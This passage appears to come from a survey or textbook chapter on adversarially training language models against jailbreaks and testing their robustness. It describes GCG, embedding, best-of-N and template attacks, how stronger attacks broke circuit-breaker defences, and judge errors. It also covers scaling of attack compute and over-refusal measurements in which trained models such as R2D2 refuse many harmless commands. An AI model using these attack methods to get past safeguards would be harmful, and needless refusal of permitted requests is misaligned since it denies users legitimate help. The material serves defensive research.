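The best evidence for using gradients comes from the controls in *MixAT* and in Hu and colleagues' work. In both, training on readable prompts alone left large weaknesses, which adding embedding attacks removed. On Llama 3, for example, adding embedding attacks to the diffusion prompts cut the success rate of best-of-N attacks from 88% to 0%. But the readable prompts in these controls were either random rewrites or chosen before training. Unlike SecPO, neither control searched for new prompts against the current model.

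The best evidence for the search is the fall from 89.6% to 28.2% when it replaced fixed injections under the same DPO loss. That experiment did not compare the search with gradient attacks, and Chen and colleagues did not test the models they trained on embedding attacks against an adaptive attacker.

A fair test would train two copies of a model on searched prompts, adding embedding attacks for only one, and then attack each copy with both readable searches and GCG. Chen and colleagues released their saved injections, so the trainer could run this test without repeating the search. If adding embedding attacks made readable searches less successful, the embedding attacks would be finding weaknesses that the language model had missed. If they helped only against GCG, they would matter mainly for models whose weights are public.

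## Testing a trained model

A trained model can do well in tests for reasons unrelated to robustness. The attack may have stopped too early or followed useless gradients, or the model may refuse almost everything. Each of the following tests catches one kind of failure. A failure in either of the first two makes the later results hard to trust, so they come first.

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
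| Training attack with more steps and restarts | The model resists only short searches |
| Embedding attack without a limit | The attack is badly tuned, or the gradients are misleading |
| Attacks of other kinds | Protection covers little beyond the training attack |
| Harmless requests with the chat template on | The model refuses ordinary users |
| Error bars on every rate | A difference between models is due to chance |

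Testing a model on many random inputs can't replace a search, because random tests can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a good search might find it quickly.

### More steps and more starting points

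The tester first repeats the training attack with the same perturbation set and radius but runs it for longer. A model with catastrophic overfitting will withstand the short attack but not the longer one. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting attack success against the number of steps, then doubling the steps to check that success no longer rises.

A flat curve can still mislead if every search starts from the same place. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends repeating an attack several times on each input if its starting point is random. An embedding attack can start from different random shifts inside the radius, and GCG can start from different suffixes. If each start has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten starts will succeed about 40% of the time.

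*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports how more steps and more random restarts affected an attack on an image classifier. Raising the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which suggested that further searching would achieve little. With 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. That figure is from a subset of 1,000 images, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

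### An attack that ought to succeed

Next, the tester removes the radius limit from the embedding attack. The attacker can then replace the prompt's vectors with almost any others, including ones that act like an instruction to repeat the target sentence. A model that can still follow instructions should produce that sentence, so a low success rate suggests a problem with the test.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found such a problem with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to redirect the activations behind harmful answers. The original evaluation reported that unlimited embedding attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time on a protected Mistral 7B and 9.6% on a protected Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack to use only the signs of the gradients, start from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, and sample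 an answer after every five steps, for 20 answers in all.

The first two changes raised the attack's success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama, and adding the third raised it to 100% on both. Sampling 20 answers also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake, so Schwinn and Geisler read some of the answers themselves. They found that one of 20 answers labeled harmful was harmless, and three of 20 labeled safe were harmful. The jump to 100% therefore doesn't look like a judging error.

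They hadn't tuned any settings, so the original low rates came mostly from a poor attack. If an unlimited attack fails, the tester should first try other step sizes and starting points. If the attack succeeds, that doesn't count against a model that users can reach only through text. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained passed this check.

### Other signs of misleading gradients

The expectation that unlimited attacks succeed comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the same conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on unusable gradients.

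Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. Attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
3. An unlimited attack doesn't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling inside the radius finds bad inputs that the gradient attack misses.
5. A larger radius doesn't increase success.

The second sign can be misleading for chat models. PAIR broke R2D2 far more often than GCG did, but the two attacks search different sets of prompts. It is fairer to compare GCG with a gradient-free suffix search such as BEAST. If BEAST found working suffixes where GCG found none, the gradients would be suspect.

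A model can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes an image defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence passed all five checks, but an attack that averaged gradients over the noise broke it.

Another check is to plot the loss along two directions from an input, one toward a known bad input and one at right angles to the first. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for an image defence and found a spiky surface on which ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to make progress. The plot takes little computation and would have exposed the problem before publication.

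### Attacks of other kinds

Different attacks built on PGD mostly find the same weaknesses, so Tramèr and colleagues recommend adding attacks that use substantially different strategies. Hu and colleagues' tests with best-of-N and diffusion prompts show how much a tester can miss by running only GCG.

| Model and defence | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% |
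| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 9% | 11% | 92% |

A tester can combine such results by counting the requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

Attacks should also adapt to the defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 recent defences in 2025 and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported almost no successes. For an adversarially trained model, one simple adaptation is to change the target, for example from "Sure, here is a soup recipe" to "Of course, start by chopping". Training lowers the probability of particular openings, so a GCG attack that aims for the same words tests the model on the openings it was trained most to avoid.

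Rewording the requests is another quick test. The phrase "Could you please", which got R2D2 to answer harmless requests, also worked on some harmful ones, so Xhonneux and colleagues reworded 40 harmful requests politely. R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them, close to the 14.2% HarmBench found for plain requests, so politeness doesn't seem to have weakened it much on average. The true rate may be higher, because the automatic judge missed several harmful answers. Mistral complied with 42.5% of the polite requests before CAT and 15% after.

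### The judge as a source of error

Adversarial training changes a model's writing style, which can affect the judge's verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that style alone could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses 10% of those. The measured success rate is then 27%. If training changes only the style and the judge now misses 34%, the measured rate falls to about 20%, although 30% of the answers are still harmful.

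Apologies are a particular concern because CAT teaches models to begin with "Sorry". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found LLM judges unreliable for measuring robustness. It cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A tester should therefore read a sample of each model's answers, including some that the judge called safe.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers often don't report the tokenizer, chat template or quantisation (the rounding of weights to save memory), although each can change the results. The safest choice is to test the model with the settings its users will have.

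### Usefulness with the chat template on

Chat services always add a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Common ability tests such as MMLU and ARC usually leave it out, so a model can refuse most requests in conversation and still do well on these tests. In its usual form, ARC can't detect refusals because it only compares the probabilities of the listed answers.

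Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 40 harmless commands, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and checked the answers by hand. They also asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template applied and counted refusals.

| Model | Harmless commands answered | MMLU questions refused, template on | MMLU score, template off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 97.5% | 0 | 69.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 20 | 67.3% |
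| Zephyr 7B, original | 100% | 0 | 60.3% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 99% | 217 | 56.7% |
| R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 61.7% |

R2D2 had a higher MMLU score than the original Zephyr but answered only 17 of the 40 harmless commands. Turning the template on for MMLU reveals part of the problem, since R2D2 then refused 5% of the questions. But Phi-3 refused only 20 MMLU questions after CAT and more than a third of the commands. Zephyr did the reverse, so a tester needs both kinds of prompt. (Zephyr's 99% can't be exact, because one refusal in 40 would give 97.5%.)

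Harmless prompts that look harmful are a harder test. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 66% of such prompts before CAT and 46% after it. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 63.7%, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the change. After latent adversarial training, Llama answered 44% of the prompts. Qwen2.5 14B answered 75% before training, 54% after CAT and 39% after MixAT with GCG.

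### How uncertain a rate from 40 requests is

R2D2's 17 answers out of 40 are an estimate of how often it would answer similar commands in general. The usual 95% interval for a rate p̂ measured on n requests is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is unreliable on small tests. If no attack succeeds, p̂ is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the tester were certain that the model is safe. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals in their simulations contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

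They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for small yes-or-no tests.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
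| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 17 of 40 | 27.2% to 57.8% | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 20 of 400 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

R2D2's true rate could therefore be from about 29% to 58%. Even the top of that range is far below the original Zephyr's 40 out of 40, so the needless refusals are real, though their exact frequency is uncertain. A reported attack success rate of 5% is much less informative, because the true rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 16%. Testing ten times as many requests would make that interval about a third as wide.

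Comparing two defences is harder still. GCG broke Gemma on 2 of 40 requests after CAT and on 7 of the same 40 after CAPO. In the case most favourable to CAT, CAPO also failed on both of the requests where CAT failed, so the models differ on five requests. If the two were equally robust, all five differences would favour the same model one time in 16, so even in this case the 12.5-point gap isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

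These intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for the judge's mistakes, the attack's randomness or the variation between training runs. They also assume that the requests are independent, but a benchmark may contain several requests about the same subject, and attacks on these tend to succeed or fail together. The true uncertainty is then larger.

### A scaling study of attack and defence

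Even a precise success rate describes only one model under one attack budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examines how this rate changes as the model, the training and the attack are scaled up. The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, and adversarially trained the Qwen models with up to 7 billion.

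Most of the experiments used classifiers, because even very small models can classify text well and wrong labels are easy to count. The six tasks included detecting spam, rating film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's label from correct to wrong.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

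Adversarial training then went in rounds:

1. Run GCG against the current model on 200 new examples and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from unmodified text, favouring attacks that are recent or have a high loss.
3. Train on them, save the model and start the next round.

Howe and colleagues raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training, because attacks of a fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. They trained the largest models for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. For the main tests, they ran GCG for 128 steps, twice the training maximum.

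On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds of adversarial training. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, while accuracy on unmodified text stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round takes longer.

### Where the protection carried over

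Howe and colleagues trained only against 10-token adversarial suffixes. The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. They then inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This prefix test used only one training run per model because it took so much computation, but the failure was consistent across model sizes.

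Training on random suffixes helped much less. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from learning to ignore strange text at the end of a prompt, which larger models can already do.

### What happens when both sides double their compute

More attack steps kept helping, even against trained models. In Howe and colleagues' fits, the odds of success grow as a power of the attacker's compute κ:

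$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

Here ρ is the success rate, and a and b depend on the model and task. If a is 1, doubling the compute raises the success rate from 2% to 3.9%. Under this formula, the success rate never levels off below 100%.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a line of slope s means that the attacker's compute grows as the defender's compute to the power s. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, so when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own.

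They don't give the slopes as numbers, so the following table uses 0.5 as an example. Both sides start with one unit.

| Defender's compute | Attacker needs for 2% success | Attacker has, after matching the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 |

After the attacker and defender each double their compute four times, the attacker has four times the compute needed for a 2% success rate, so it succeeds more often than that. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that training hadn't covered.

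Defending can be worthwhile even when the slope is below 1, because the defender spends compute on training once, while the attacker spends it again on each input. In one experiment on spam, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as the model's original training, or about as much as ten of the attacks in the test. It cut the attacks' success rate from 50% to under 10%.

### Why larger models might reverse the advantage

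On the same plot, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. For a given amount of adversarial training compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. A defender who moves to a larger model can therefore do better than the line for any single model size suggests.

Suppose that after one unit of compute is spent training a small model, an attack on it also takes one unit. Training the same model with four units raises the attacker's compute to 2, a slope of 0.5. Training a larger model with four units might raise it to 8. Compared with the small model trained with one unit, the defender's compute has grown by a factor of 4 and the attacker's by 8, a slope of 1.5. If this pattern continued, attacks would eventually take more compute than defence, even though further training of any one model would still favour the attacker.

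This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. The defender's axis also leaves out the computation needed to create the larger model, which is far more than adversarial training takes. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a developer who wants the larger model anyway. Part of the attacker's extra computation comes from running a larger model, and an attacker can avoid that part by searching on a smaller one.

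Howe and colleagues used GCG in the inner search. They note that attacks on embeddings or activations need less compute, so training with those attacks might also shift the balance between attacker and defender in the defender's favour.

### Plotting risk against attack compute

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed reporting an attack's success rate as a curve against compute instead of as a single number. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A forward pass through a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. The total includes the compute used by the target model, any model that writes attacks, and the judge.

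For each number of attack steps, the tester plots the share of requests broken so far against the average compute spent per request. Two numbers summarise the curve: the compute at which half the requests are broken, and average efficiency, which is the area under the curve divided by the largest compute on it. If an attack breaks every request on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, its success rate is 100% on both, but the curves look very different.

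Ehghaghi and colleagues ran up to ten steps of GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed jailbreak templates on 200 HarmBench requests. The table shows the compute, in trillions of FLOPs, needed to succeed on half the requests, and the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | GCG: compute | GCG: success | Templates: compute | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
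| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute for GCG rose by a factor of 20, while the compute for the templates, a much easier attack, rose by a factor of only 2.8. Most of the increase for GCG comes from model size, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each GCG step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute. This makes the larger model look well protected against GCG, even though it looks hardly protected against the templates.

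The template figures depend heavily on the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads long inputs. By the paper's formula, judging an answer takes more compute than producing it, even for the largest target. Because the judge adds the same amount of compute for every model, it hides much of the difference between them. The stated input lengths imply about 30 trillion FLOPs per judgement, but the total reported for the smallest model is only 8.2 trillion. The absolute figures are therefore doubtful, and testers should report the judge's compute separately.

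Safety training on one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. Training Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning to resist readable jailbreaks lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

Searching on a smaller model takes less compute but may limit the attack's success. GCG suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and success levelled off as the search continued. A plot of success against compute shows whether more compute would have helped, which a single success rate can't.

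Ten GCG steps are very few compared with the usual 500, so a model may have stayed below 50% only because the search was too short. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test R2D2 or any model trained with embedding or latent attacks. A tester could plot curves for such a model before and after training, using the same attacks with much more compute. If the new curve rises later but reaches the same height, the training has made attacks take more compute without preventing them.
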